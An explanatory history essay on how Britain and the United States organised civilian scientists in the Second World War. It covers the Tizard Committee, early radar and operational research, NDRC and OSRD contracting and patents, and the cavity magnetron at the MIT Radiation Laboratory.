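# Allied science in the Second World War as an advantage in producing innovations

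## What is an advantage in producing innovations, and where did the Allied one begin?

Between 1939 and 1945, Britain and the United States put thousands of civilian scientists to work on the war against Germany, Italy and Japan. They invented weapons, found better ways to use the armed forces' existing equipment, and devised ways to counter enemy inventions. Most accounts focus on particular devices, especially radar and the atomic bomb. Because new devices kept appearing throughout the war, we can also ask how good each country was at producing them.

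An innovation-generating advantage is a lasting ability to invent, field and adapt military methods faster than an opponent. A better weapon helps only until the enemy copies it or finds a way to reduce its effect, but this ability remains useful after any one weapon or method has lost its value. A country can have this advantage without having the best weapon at a given moment. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a history for Pentagon planners, German prototype radar sets in 1939 were better than almost all the British ones, yet only Britain had an air defence organisation that could use radar effectively.

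### The innovation cycle

Military innovation follows a repeating sequence called the innovation cycle. Somebody finds a problem, researchers look for an answer, factories produce it, forces use it in the field, and people learn from the results, which usually reveal the next problem. Any of the five steps can delay the cycle, and a brilliant laboratory shortens only the research.

Suppose two imaginary countries, North and South, are at war. North completes the cycle in six months and South in twelve, and each fields one new device per cycle. Each also has a second team that starts work on a countermeasure the day an enemy device appears. The countermeasure takes one cycle to field and then cancels the device completely.

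North brings out its first device in January, a second in July and a third the following January, when South's answer to the first arrives. From then on, South always faces two devices that it cannot yet answer. South brings out its own new device once a year, and North cancels it after six months, so South has nothing in effect half the time. On average, North has two working devices and South has half of one, a ratio of four to one from a cycle only twice as fast. If the cycles last a months for North and b months for South, the averages are b/a and a/b, and the ratio between them is (b/a)². The ratio of cycle lengths is squared because the faster side both produces more often and cancels sooner.

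This calculation may not hold in a real war. The example treats all devices as equally valuable, but North's faster pace won't help if South's one device a year is powerful enough to end the war. North's advantage also depends on a long war, because in one that lasts five months, the weapons already in stock matter far more. North must not run out of good ideas, and its factories and training schools must keep pace with its laboratories, since a new device every six months is of little use if squadrons wait two years for it. Finally, South must not be able to shorten its own cycle, for instance by copying captured equipment.

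### The war in outline

The war set the Allies, led by Britain and its empire, the United States, the Soviet Union and France, against the Axis powers of Germany, Italy and Japan, according to the National Army Museum's *Second World War*. In Europe it began when Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Germany defeated France by June 1940, and that summer the German air force, the Luftwaffe, tried to destroy the Royal Air Force (RAF) as a prelude to invasion. It failed in this campaign, the Battle of Britain, and turned to bombing British cities by night until May 1941. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor that December brought the United States into the war. The Axis lost ground on most fronts from 1943, and Allied armies landed in Normandy in June 1944. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Japan in August, so the war lasted long enough for many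 cycles of innovation.

Britain also had to keep its sea routes open. German submarines, or U-boats, hunted merchant ships in the Atlantic, so the Allies grouped those ships into convoys protected by warships and sometimes aircraft. The convoys brought food, weapons and troops (Canadian War Museum, *Battle of the Atlantic*). *Role of Radar in Microwaves* (Skolnik, 2002) points out that submarines of the time had to surface, usually at night, to travel fast or recharge their batteries. An aircraft that could find a small object on a dark sea would therefore be a serious threat to them.

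### How radar finds things

A radar transmitter sends out very short pulses of radio waves. Anything solid in the way reflects a little of the energy, and a receiver picks up the echo between pulses. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, so an echo that arrives after a delay t comes from an object at distance R = ct/2. The product is halved because the pulse travels out and back. An echo that arrives after 200 millionths of a second comes from an object 30 kilometres away.

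Direction is harder to measure, and it depends on the antenna. Waves from all parts of a flat antenna arrive in step straight ahead of it and reinforce one another. Off to one side, they have travelled slightly different distances, and they cancel once the difference across the whole antenna reaches one wavelength. The beam's width, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a beam five degrees wide needs an antenna about eleven or twelve wavelengths across. That is about 115 metres for 10-metre waves and 17 metres for 1.5-metre waves, both far too wide for an aircraft, but only a little over a metre for 10-centimetre waves.

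Chain Home, the line of early warning stations that Britain built before the war, worked at 25 to 30 megahertz, a wavelength of 10 to 12 metres. It had fixed masts up to 110 metres tall and spread radio waves across the sky like a floodlight.

### From death ray to early warning

The British effort began in June 1934, when A. P. Rowe, who worked for the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, collected and read everything he could find on air defence, fifty-three files in all. Allison (1981) recounts in *New Eye for the Navy* that Rowe found careful thought about fighters and balloons but hardly any attempt to get help from science. Rowe warned in a memorandum that Britain would probably lose any war that started within ten years unless it had some new method, though he admitted that he could not think of one.

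His chief, Harry Wimperis, went outside the ministry for ideas. The Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence first met on 28 January 1935 and was soon known as the Tizard Committee, after its chairman Henry Tizard, a chemist who ran Imperial College in London. Its members included the physiologist A. V. Hill, the physicist Patrick Blackett and Wimperis, with Rowe as secretary. Tizard had no power to give orders, but he had access to senior levels of government. That February a minister told Parliament that the committee's investigation was urgent and that its findings would go to the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's senior defence body, as Hansard (1935) records. Two years later another minister told the House that the committee was "continuously at work", according to Hansard (1937), so it was a standing group that could take up a new problem after dealing with one.

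Wimperis had asked Robert Watson-Watt, who headed radio research at the National Physical Laboratory, whether a beam of radio energy could disable an aircraft or its pilot. Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that the power required was unattainable. But Post Office engineers had noticed that aircraft disturbed radio signals, so Watson-Watt and Wilkins suggested using radio to detect bombers instead. Their second memorandum, in February, already included using pulses to measure range and a device to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

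On 26 February 1935 they tried the basic idea in a field near Daventry, with a BBC short-wave station as the transmitter and a receiver in a van. According to the Science Museum Group's *Radar apparatus for the detection of radio echoes from aircraft*, the catalogue entry for the receiver, a Heyford bomber flew back and forth at 5,000 feet, and the trace on the screen moved when the aircraft was eight miles off. Rowe, the only witness from the service ministries, was clear that the test had shown an aircraft was in the vicinity but had not located it. This was enough for the Treasury to allow £12,300 for the first year. A small team at Orfordness on the east coast was tracking aircraft at 47 kilometres by mid-June 1935 and at 90 by September. In December the Treasury allowed a further £60,000 for five stations, and by September 1939 the radar contracts came to £10 million.

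Britain gained its advantage in radar without being first. Skolnik counts eight countries that developed radar independently in the mid-1930s, and Robert Page at the US Naval Research Laboratory detected pulse echoes from an aircraft two months before the British test at Daventry. Allison finds that the two tests had similar aims and results but drew quite different responses. American radar started as a laboratory discovery and had to compete for funds. As late as 1936, the US Army could find $80,000 for its own project only by cutting other research. In Britain, the demand came from officials who feared German bombers and were looking for anything that might stop them.

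The British lead had other causes besides organisation. The British engineers were building fixed stations on land, so they could ignore the limits on size, weight and ruggedness that slowed the American naval team. Watson-Watt also firmly believed in giving the forces the third-best design because, he said, "the second best comes too late, the best never comes".

### Working out how to use it

An early warning is useless if the fighters cannot reach the bombers in time. Tizard saw this early, and in the summer of 1936 he persuaded the RAF to run trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London. He wanted to know how long an interception would take if the controllers learned a bomber's approximate position ten minutes before it reached the coast.

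Campbell, in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, reconstructs the trials from the archives. At first the bombers flew straight from a known starting point, and the fighters met them in 26 runs out of 28. When the bombers began changing course at will, the controllers had to keep working out new headings, and some interceptions failed. Tizard suggested a simpler method, in which the controller would draw a line between fighter and bomber, note the angle between that line and the bomber's course, and send the fighter off at the same angle from the other end. If the two aircraft flew at equal speeds, they would meet at the tip of the resulting triangle. By April 1937, in 85 per cent of twenty trials, the controllers could bring fighters within three miles of a bomber that was changing height, speed and course.

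Campbell's archival account shows that participants at a meeting on 21 April 1937 noted that no radar had so far been available for these exercises. This contradicts the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which describes the exercises as using a radar station. The RAF was learning how to use radar before it had any, so two steps of the cycle that normally follow one another were happening at the same time.

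When the first stations came into service, their reports disagreed. Chain Home measured range well but direction badly, as expected with such long waves. During the 1938 air exercises, a small team under E. C. Williams found that it was best to ignore the bearings and locate an aircraft where the ranges from two stations crossed, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). The team also helped to develop the filter room, where staff merged conflicting reports into a single track and telephoned it to the operations rooms that directed the fighters. A plot could travel from a radar station to a fighter airfield's control room in as little as four minutes. In the 1939 exercises, observers noticed that tracks often went missing when a raid crossed from one section to the next, and they proposed assigning one officer solely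 to keep the tracks continuous. None of these changes required a better radar set. Rowe seems to have coined the term "operational research" for this use of data and mathematics to improve military operations. Americans later called it operations research.

It would be wrong to credit the scientists with the whole system. The RAF had inherited plotting tables and telephone networks from the defence of London in the First World War, and radar fed into them. Nor was the collaboration always smooth. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, complained in December 1937 that he had learned of one trial programme by chance. (Campbell, who reports this, is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, the officer on the other side of the quarrel.)

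The British Army is close to a control case. It had access to the same physics and funded its own radar research, but the War Office wanted scientists to follow orders and keep quiet about tactics. The Army's first radar for anti-aircraft guns gave accurate ranges, poor bearings and no elevation. Nobody had worked out how to connect the sets to the guns, and crews were improvising links during the first month of the Battle of Britain.

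German radar in 1939 had finer resolution and was more sturdily built than British radar. On the second day of the war it detected British bombers approaching the port of Wilhelmshaven, but the German fighters were only taking off as the bombers turned for home. By 18 December the defenders were quicker and destroyed at least half of another British force, so Germany could learn too, at least locally. But it had no equivalent of the British filter room, and its commanders treated radar mainly as a way to use fewer ground observers.

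### The next problem

Tizard turned to the next problem before the first air defence system was finished, which is stronger evidence of a lasting ability to innovate than one good system. He reasoned that if the day defences worked, the Germans would come at night, when a fighter pilot three miles from a bomber would see nothing. The fighter would need its own radar. E. G. Bowen, who got the job of building one, remembered starting from a transmitter that weighed about ten tons.

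By 1937 Bowen's group was flying radar sets that operated at a wavelength of 1.5 metres. One of them found the aircraft carrier *Courageous* through heavy cloud during fleet exercises that September. This was the beginning of ASV (air-to-surface-vessel) radar, which aircraft later used against U-boats. The night fighter version did worse because its beam was so broad that much of the pulse hit the ground, and the ground echo swamped everything farther away than the aircraft's own height. A fighter one mile up could not detect a bomber more than a mile ahead. Six of these sets were in aircraft when war broke out, and they achieved very little before an improved model arrived in the autumn of 1940.

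The solution was a narrower beam, and calculations pointed to a wavelength of about 10 centimetres. The magnetrons of the late 1930s produced roughly ten watts at that wavelength, Skolnik notes, far too little for air defence. The cavity magnetron, which produced enough power, first ran at the University of Birmingham in February 1940.

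## How did Britain and the United States organise their scientists?

When the cavity magnetron first ran in February 1940, British scientists had been working on air defence for five years, and the United States had no equivalent of the Tizard Committee. The National Academy of Sciences could study a military question only if a government department asked it to, and it had no laboratories and no funds from Congress. The Army and Navy had laboratories, but according to *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of the American effort, routine testing was likely to swamp them as soon as war broke out.

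In 1940 Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer and former dean of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research body. He also chaired the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, on which officers and civilians together directed research on flight, and he wanted a similar committee for every other kind of weapon. His allies were Karl Compton, the president of MIT, James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Frank Jewett, who headed both the National Academy of Sciences and Bell Telephone Laboratories. Bush took the proposal to President Roosevelt on 12 June, and the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) formally came into being on 27 June.

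Earlier arrangements had relied on the armed forces to know what they needed and ask for it. *Research and Development*, a chapter of the US Navy's administrative history of the war, explains that Bush's group thought this no longer worked, because officers didn't know enough about current science to judge what they could reasonably request. The scientists therefore had to be able to propose and fund projects themselves, and Roosevelt gave the committee money from his own discretionary budget. This independence was probably the committee's most important feature, because it allowed work to start on a problem before any general or admiral had noticed it.

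NDRC had eight members, including one Army and one Navy officer, and divided its work among five subject divisions. It chose to pay universities and firms for research rather than run its own laboratories. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) calls this radical for its time, since the federal government had funded very little outside research except in agriculture. A year later Roosevelt placed NDRC inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush as director. NDRC's job had been to show that a device was practicable and then hand it to the forces. OSRD could also carry devices through development, and it added a committee for medicine.

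### From a problem to a letter of intent

Ideas for projects could come from the Army and Navy, an Allied government or the scientists. The Army gave NDRC three lists of research projects a week before the committee officially existed. But according to the Navy's history, projects originated outside the forces just as often as inside them. Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began in the sections, the small specialist groups within each division, where civilian experts met officers who knew the problem in the field.

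One such problem was how to measure oxygen. Airmen at high altitude depend on its partial pressure, the share of the total gas pressure that oxygen supplies. On 3 October 1940, Conant's chemistry division met in Washington and heard that the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure this in breathing equipment. Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had come east for the meeting. Baxter recounts that Pauling spent several days looking for a physical property that sets oxygen apart from other common gases. He settled on its response to a magnet, which is much stronger than theirs. His four-page *Letter from Linus Pauling to James B. Conant*, dated 9 October 1940, described an instrument based on this property. By 1 November he and an assistant, Reuben Wood, had a working prototype, according to the Wood Library-Museum's catalogue entry *Beckman D2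 Oxygen Analyzer*.

Under the usual procedure of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a section turned an idea into a basic proposal with a plan of action, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The full committee voted on proposals at its weekly meetings and forwarded them to Vannevar Bush for the final decision. Bush could authorise urgent requests immediately. From March 1941, members normally received proposals before the meeting so that the Army and Navy representatives could compare them with work already under way in their own laboratories. Once a project was approved, NDRC could send the contractor a letter of intent, and work could begin while lawyers drafted the contract. Gross and Sampat report that the review could take less than a week.

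A contractor could do much of a project's work with only a letter authorising it. In June 1941 Pauling began corresponding about a new version of the meter for the Navy's rebreather, a breathing set that reuses exhaled gas. Bush authorised the work by letter on 25 July and promised a contract for $4,250 as soon as possible. In February Pauling (1942) wrote to Washington that he had finished three-quarters of the work and still had no contract. If he had waited for one, the Navy would have lost nearly seven months. By July 1942 the Caltech project had produced a final report, *Improvements in the Design of an Instrument for Measuring the Partial Pressure* (1942), which covered the construction of five instruments.

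Bush judged projects first by whether they would help to win the current war. Gross and Sampat note that he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rocketry because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. He also kept NDRC out of borderline fields such as steelmaking and synthetic rubber. When nobody could tell which approach to a problem would succeed, the agency often paid for several at once.

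### Choosing the researchers

In the summer of 1940 Jewett wrote to ask the heads of 725 colleges and universities about their staff and facilities. Conant followed up with fifty that had extensive facilities for advanced research. By early August the NDRC had compiled the replies into a report that its staff called "the Bible". On 29 August the committee approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions, and work was under way on campuses across the country by the start of the September term.

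The NDRC went to the universities first because it expected industry to be overloaded with weapons orders. It looked for institutions that could start work with the fewest new people, buildings and instruments, and it put speed and quality ahead of cost or an even spread of money around the country.

The original plan was to leave scientists in their own laboratories. This suited a project as small as Pauling's, but radar and rockets needed airfields and firing ranges. Even the chemists, who tried for months to avoid central laboratories, found they were spending too much time travelling to consult one another. NDRC therefore paid several universities to host large laboratories with staff from all over the country. The biggest was the MIT Radiation Laboratory (Rad Lab), which worked on microwave radar.

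### Contracts and patents

NDRC deliberately kept its contracts loose. A contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and send in a final report by a certain date, and NDRC left the method to the researchers. Because the contracts were for research rather than a finished device, a scientist could try something risky without breaking the contract if it failed. Contracts were short, often about six months, with an informal understanding that NDRC would extend them if the work went well. The agency paid overheads as well as direct research costs, which was new.

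Patents were harder to agree on, and several firms refused to sign contracts under NDRC's first terms. Those terms let NDRC alone decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for.

Companies objected to NDRC's patent terms. A radio company, for example, might have spent ten years and its own money developing a vacuum tube before NDRC asked it to lend its best engineers, at cost, to adapt the tube for a military set. Even if the change was small and the company might have made it anyway in a few years, the government could take the patent on it, license it to the company's competitors and refuse the company a licence. Irvin Stewart, NDRC's executive secretary, later acknowledged in his history of the agency that firms had faced this risk.

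After long negotiations NDRC offered a different clause, known as the "long form". The contractor had the first right to patent an invention, and in return the government received a permanent, royalty-free licence to make and use it for military and national defence purposes. The contractor had to report every invention, and if it chose not to apply for a patent, the government could apply and give the contractor a free licence. NDRC had tried and failed to get a licence covering all government uses. The imaginary radio company would therefore keep its commercial market, and the Army could still have the tube made without paying royalties.

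The original "short form" clause remained in use where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. It covered radar at MIT, rockets at Caltech, submarine detection at Columbia University and the medical contracts. Contracts for research on atomic fission began with the long form, but the government renegotiated them once a bomb looked possible.

This compromise did little harm to the war effort, since the forces gave up nothing they needed to fight. The public bore the disadvantages after the war. Senator Harley Kilgore and his allies wanted research money distributed more broadly and the public to have more say in how it was spent. Critics also complained that OSRD had given away rights to inventions that taxpayers had funded (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *Crisis Innovation*).

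### Getting devices into use

To help turn working laboratory models into weapons, OSRD's Engineering and Transition Office looked for manufacturers that could build enough units for a field trial, which might mean a single radar set or thousands of rockets. In urgent cases OSRD's contractors made small batches themselves in what they called crash programmes.

Field trials went wrong when nobody who understood the device was present. Military testers invented their own tests, misused the equipment or drew the wrong conclusions. A bad first impression could set a programme back by months, so in October 1943 Bush created an Office of Field Service to send scientists out with the equipment. By the end of the war it had sent more than 300 scientists and technicians overseas, two-thirds of them to the Pacific. They trained crews, helped with maintenance and reported what needed improving.

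The job didn't suit everyone. Compton recalled two able scientists who took roughly the same route through the far Pacific a few months apart. One constantly struggled with red tape and felt slighted by officers. The other was surprised to be asked about red tape, because whenever he had wanted to go somewhere, he had gone to the airport and asked for a lift.

To coordinate research, the Army and Navy assigned liaison officers to individual projects, and an Advisory Council brought together the heads of the main research agencies. OSRD kept an office in London and the British kept one in Washington, after the Tizard Mission began an exchange of secrets in the autumn of 1940. Security rules hindered coordination by restricting classified information to people who needed it for their own work.

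Bush also wanted scientists to have a say in strategy. From May 1942 he chaired a committee on new weapons under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces. Baxter considers the committee only a partial solution, since it never had contact with the staff officers who drew up the war plans.

### The scale of the American effort

In June 1940 Bush suggested that NDRC might spend $5 million in its first year, which some of those present thought very high. Gross and Sampat put the budget at $6.2 million for 1940–41, $39.6 million for 1941–42 and $142.5 million for 1942–43. By mid-1946 OSRD had spent more than $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 prices, on more than 2,500 contracts. Spending over the last three financial years therefore averaged about $116 million a year.

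A lack of money almost never held back the work. When Congress was late passing its spending bills in July 1941, MIT's trustees guaranteed half a million dollars for the salaries of key Rad Lab staff, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. personally agreed to guarantee the same amount.

OSRD itself stayed small, with at most 1,500 personnel, 850 of them full-time paid employees. Most of the scientists worked for its contractors, and the Rad Lab alone grew to nearly 4,000 people. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, OSRD research had involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists, as measured by the directory *American Men of Science*. When the United States entered the war, OSRD had already had more than a year to organise these scientists.

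These figures cover only part of American military research. According to the Navy's history, the government spent about $3 billion on war research, excluding the atomic bomb, so OSRD accounted for less than a fifth of the total. The Navy alone spent nearly $168 million on research and development in 1944. OSRD mattered more for the research it could start and the scientists it could reach than for its share of the spending.

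The agency's research spending was highly concentrated. Gross and Sampat compiled the contracts from its official records and found that MIT received $106.8 million, or 23 per cent of the total, and Caltech $76.6 million, or 17 per cent. The top ten universities together received 61.5 per cent and the top ten firms 12.5 per cent. Western Electric, the largest industrial contractor, received $15.2 million. About three-quarters of NDRC's spending went to Massachusetts, California and New York.

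This concentration came partly from the size of a few projects. The Rad Lab accounted for 94 per cent of MIT's money, and rockets and guided missiles for 95 per cent of Caltech's. Any university that hosted either programme would have risen to the top of the list. It is hard to say whether a wider spread would have worked as well, because NDRC never tried it for its largest programmes.

### The British arrangement

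In Britain more of the work stayed inside the government. The radar team that had started at Orfordness moved to Bawdsey Manor in 1936 and to Dundee when war broke out. It moved to Worth Matravers, on the Dorset coast, in May 1940 and inland to Malvern around May 1942. The team belonged first to the Air Ministry and then to the Ministry of Aircraft Production, and in November 1940 it became the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), according to the University of Manchester's *Telecommunications Research Establishment (T.R.E)*. Its staff worked for the government, so it did not need the contracts and patent clauses that took up so much of NDRC's time.

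Scientists also advised from inside the ministries, as Wimperis had done, or sat on committees like Tizard's. British science had a direct link to the War Council. Baxter notes that Americans cited this link when they argued that scientists should have a say in American strategic planning.

A. P. Rowe, the official whose memorandum had helped to start the radar effort, ran TRE. In 1940 he began inviting senior officers to meet his staff on Sundays, at first in the Grosvenor Hotel in Swanage and later at Malvern. Bournemouth University's *A.P.Rowe and his 'Sunday Soviets'* describes these meetings, which became known as the "Sunday Soviets", as very informal, with even the most junior staff encouraged to put forward ideas. The people with the power to decide were in the room, so they could adopt a good idea immediately. An American proposal might need a section meeting, a committee vote and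 Bush's signature before it was adopted.

Purbeck Radar, a local history group, credits the meetings with Gee, Oboe and H2S, three systems for guiding bombers to their targets. This probably gives the meetings too much credit, since each system also needed long technical work. But the meetings did let scientists talk directly with the people who would use their equipment. Baxter concedes that British scientists found it much easier than Americans to talk to men just back from the front. TRE had this contact in 1940, while OSRD did not set up its Office of Field Service until late 1943.

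The government could also redirect a ministry laboratory more easily. A TRE veteran recalled in a Web of Stories interview that as the German army approached Paris in 1940, Rowe received an order "from the highest level" to divert all his staff from their early work on centimetric radar. By this account, Britain came close to abandoning the technology when it mattered most. Bush made a similar comparison in his foreword to the 1968 edition of Baxter's book. He described British research as split among many groups that depended largely on money from military channels, and added that Churchill interfered where Roosevelt did not. Bush was praising his own agency, though he also said that the British made their system work.

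Both Britain and the United States used university and government laboratories, so they differed less than a contrast between British ministries and American universities suggests. Researchers at a British university developed the cavity magnetron, and the General Electric Company, a British firm, turned it into a sealed tube that an aircraft could carry. The United States had large government laboratories, one of which caused Vannevar Bush considerable trouble.

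### Frictions

In the autumn of 1940 the US Navy asked the National Academy to study its defences against submarines. At the end of January 1941 the Academy's committee delivered its report to the director of the Naval Research Laboratory, who was also the Navy Secretary's technical aide. After a month without a reply, Jewett pressed for action. The director forwarded the report in March but opposed most of it. He wrote that the only reason to accept such a recommendation would be pressure from certain well-known scientists, and that NDRC must be subordinate to his laboratory.

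The letter backfired. Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, saw that this attitude would ruin cooperation with civilian scientists, and he asked the aeronautical engineer Jerome Hunsaker for advice. In July 1941 Knox put the laboratory under the Navy's Bureau of Ships and created a Coordinator of Research and Development to deal with outside scientists. Hunsaker took the post himself but soon recommended that a naval officer replace him, because he had found that winning the Navy's confidence mattered more than winning the scientists'. The coordinator had little formal power. When he asked for reports from naval battles to show scientists how their equipment had performed, the Navy refused, saying they contained tactical information. Much of the information still reached him indirectly, sometimes through the War Department.

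OSRD's own divisions also disputed which of them was responsible for some work. Radar that aimed guns, for example, concerned both the radar division and the fire control division. Gross and Sampat report that the agency settled one such dispute by setting up a joint project, and that Bush ruled on another.

Constant turnover among officers made liaison with the forces difficult. A scientist might spend weeks finding the right officers, then learn on his next visit that one had gone to sea and another to Europe. OSRD eased the problem by keeping contacts at several levels of the military but never solved it. Some of the officers who stayed tried to tell laboratories how to do their research, and the Navy had to replace several of them.

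The draft was a more serious threat, because trained people were the one resource OSRD could not buy. From 1943 a government committee kept a Reserved List of scientists, which eventually had about 7,000 names, to help local draft boards decide whom to leave in the laboratories. In February 1944 Roosevelt ordered a review of every deferment for men under 26, a group that included 290 of the Rad Lab's 925 staff-grade men. The Army and Navy supported the scientists' protests, and by the end of the war OSRD and its contractors had lost only 64 of the 9,766 men for whom they had requested deferments.

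Much of the record comes from people who took part. Stewart wrote the administrative history, Conant and Bush published their own accounts, and Baxter was OSRD's official historian. Gross and Sampat draw much of their description from these books, but warn that some of the participants had policies to promote. Baxter, for instance, writes that NDRC was free of the jurisdictional disputes common among new agencies in Washington, which is hard to reconcile with the Naval Research Laboratory's letter. The contract figures come from archives and are more trustworthy than the descriptions of harmony.

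### Living off existing science

OSRD paid for very little basic research, which seeks knowledge without a practical use in view. Conant thought basic research should be done before a crisis. Once the war had begun, he wrote, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account." Pauling's meter is a small example of this, since oxygen was already known to be magnetic and he saw that the Navy could use the fact.

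OSRD mostly applied existing scientific knowledge and did little to add to it. The main exception was fission, where the possible reward was so large that the agency supported fundamental research with no certain timetable. Existing knowledge was apparently enough for five years of war, but it might have run short in a much longer one. Bush cited the war effort's reliance on earlier science when he argued for government funding of basic research in peacetime.

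According to the Navy's history, Europe had produced most of the world's basic research before the war, while Americans had concentrated on applying it. German and Japanese scientists could also read much of this research in journals, so this knowledge alone cannot explain the Allied advantage.

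## How did the MIT Radiation Laboratory turn the magnetron into working radar?

Before the war, radar engineers in Britain, Germany and the United States knew the advantages of very short waves, but none had a strong enough source. The best American source, a tube called the klystron, produced about one watt at 10 centimetres, while the cavity magnetron produced thousands.

### How the magnetron works

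In an ordinary radio tube, electrons cross a gap from a heated metal cathode to a positively charged anode, and a wire grid between them turns the flow up and down. The electrons have to cross in much less time than one cycle of the wave, or the grid can't control the flow properly. A 10-centimetre wave goes through three billion cycles a second, so the crossing has to take well under a third of a billionth of a second. Engineers could shrink the gap, but a tiny tube overheats at very little power.

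The cavity magnetron is a thick block of copper with a round hole through the middle and a ring of smaller holes, the cavities, around it. A narrow slot joins each cavity to the central hole. The cathode is a rod down the middle, the block is the anode, and the space between them is a vacuum with no grid. A strong magnet sits outside, with its field parallel to the rod.

A pulse of high voltage pulls electrons off the rod towards the copper. The magnetic field bends their paths, so most of them circle the rod in a cloud. As they sweep past the slots, they drive electric charge back and forth around the cavity walls. The charge in each cavity naturally oscillates at a particular frequency, much as a bottle gives one note when somebody blows across the top. The slot acts as a capacitor with capacitance C and the wall as a single-turn coil with inductance L, so the frequency is f = 1/(2π√(LC)).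 The wavelength therefore depends mainly on the size and shape of the holes, which a machinist can cut accurately.

The oscillation's electric field across the slots then slows some electrons and speeds up others. An electron that slows down gives energy to the oscillation and drifts outwards, giving up more before it lands on the copper. One that speeds up curls back into the rod. The cloud of electrons soon takes the shape of a spoked wheel, which turns in step with the oscillation and feeds it energy. A small loop of wire in one cavity picks up the energy and carries it towards the antenna. The electrons can take several cycles to reach the copper, so the tube need not be tiny. The solid copper also carries heat away well.

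In the autumn of 1940, Bell Telephone Laboratories tested the magnetron and measured an output of about 15 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. The American Physical Society's *MIT Radiation Laboratory* gives only 400 watts, which is probably the output of the first laboratory model.

The extra power increased range, but much less than proportionally, because a radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back. The strength of the echo therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance, and the maximum range rises only with the fourth root of the transmitter's power. Going from 1 watt to 15,000 multiplies the range by about 11. If a klystron set could just detect a bomber half a mile away, the same set with a magnetron could detect it at five and a half miles, a range that made the radar practical for a night fighter.

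### The Tizard Mission

In the spring of 1940 Britain sent A. V. Hill, a member of the Tizard Committee, to explore scientific cooperation with the United States and Canada. He could do little without permission to disclose secrets, so he went home to argue for a formal exchange. The British ambassador proposed one, and Roosevelt approved it in July. Henry Tizard's party reached Washington in late August and early September. They brought a box of blueprints and a cavity magnetron, with authority to share any British government secret in return for American ones.

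The American armed forces expected to learn little from British radar. This was fair for long-wave radar, since the US Navy's shipboard set and the British set for detecting low-flying aircraft used the same frequency and shared their main features. But the United States had no radar small enough for an aircraft or even a small escort ship, as the Office of the Secretary of Defense notes.

On 19 September E. G. Bowen, who had built the RAF's first airborne radar sets, showed the magnetron to members of NDRC's Microwave Committee. The committee's chairman, Alfred Loomis, was a wealthy lawyer and banker who had taken up physics and ran a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York. The committee had spent the summer surveying American radar and had concluded that microwaves were promising but that nobody had a strong enough source of them.

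According to *How the Tizard Mission paved the way for research at MIT* (MIT News, 2015), the mission began with the aim of getting American factories to mass-produce the magnetron. Britain also gained a second radar laboratory, beyond the reach of German bombers. The Americans gained the magnetron and the benefit of Britain's year of experience using radar in war, which the US Navy soon built into its training courses. The exchange also covered atomic research and a fuze that sets off a shell near its target.

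At the end of September the visitors spent two days at Tuxedo Park, where they and the committee agreed on three projects. Radar for night fighters came first, because German bombers were attacking British cities at night. The other two were a radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns and a long-range navigation system, later called Loran, which did not use microwaves.

### A laboratory of nuclear physicists

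Radar also needed a receiver, a detector and other parts that were still to be developed, according to a National Academies history. The British visitors urged the Americans to set up a large central laboratory, and the Microwave Committee approved one on 18 October. Civilian scientists would run it without reporting directly to the military, roughly as in Britain. MIT was a suitable site because it had a few people who understood microwaves, could attract more, and was close to the sea and to Boston's airport. Karl Compton, MIT's president, worried about the effect on the campus, but the committee persuaded him to agree.

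By luck, about 600 scientists came to Boston at the end of October for a conference on applied nuclear physics. Nuclear physicists had learned to handle powerful high-frequency radio waves by building particle accelerators. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later took on many Rad Lab veterans, the core staff had signed up by the end of the conference. The name "Radiation Laboratory" disguised the radar work as nuclear physics, which outsiders thought too immature to matter in the war. The director, Lee DuBridge of the University of Rochester, was a nuclear physicist himself.

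Work began around 10 November with about 20 scientists. Gross and Sampat note that MIT did not have a final contract until several months later. Seven groups worked on the parts of a radar, such as antennas, receivers and the modulators that supply high-voltage pulses. An eighth had to make the parts work together. The staff gave themselves until early January to build a complete set.

On 4 January 1941, two days early, the Rad Lab team switched on its radar set on the roof of an MIT building and picked up echoes from the Boston skyline across the river. The set used separate antennas for sending and receiving, with a wire screen between them, but an aircraft had room for only one. With a single antenna, each outgoing pulse of several thousand watts would burn out a receiver built to detect a minute fraction of a watt. The team needed a switch that could block the pulse and then reopen within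 a few millionths of a second, since an echo from a mile away arrives after about 11 millionths. The Naval Research Laboratory had made such a switch in the 1930s, but for longer waves than the Rad Lab's microwaves. By 10 January Jim Lawson, one of the few staff members with a strong background in amateur radio, had a microwave version working with a klystron as the buffer. DuBridge telegraphed Washington, "have succeeded with one eye," meaning a single antenna.

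The first airborne set flew on 10 March. On a flight later that month, it detected surfaced submarines off New London, Connecticut, from three miles away.

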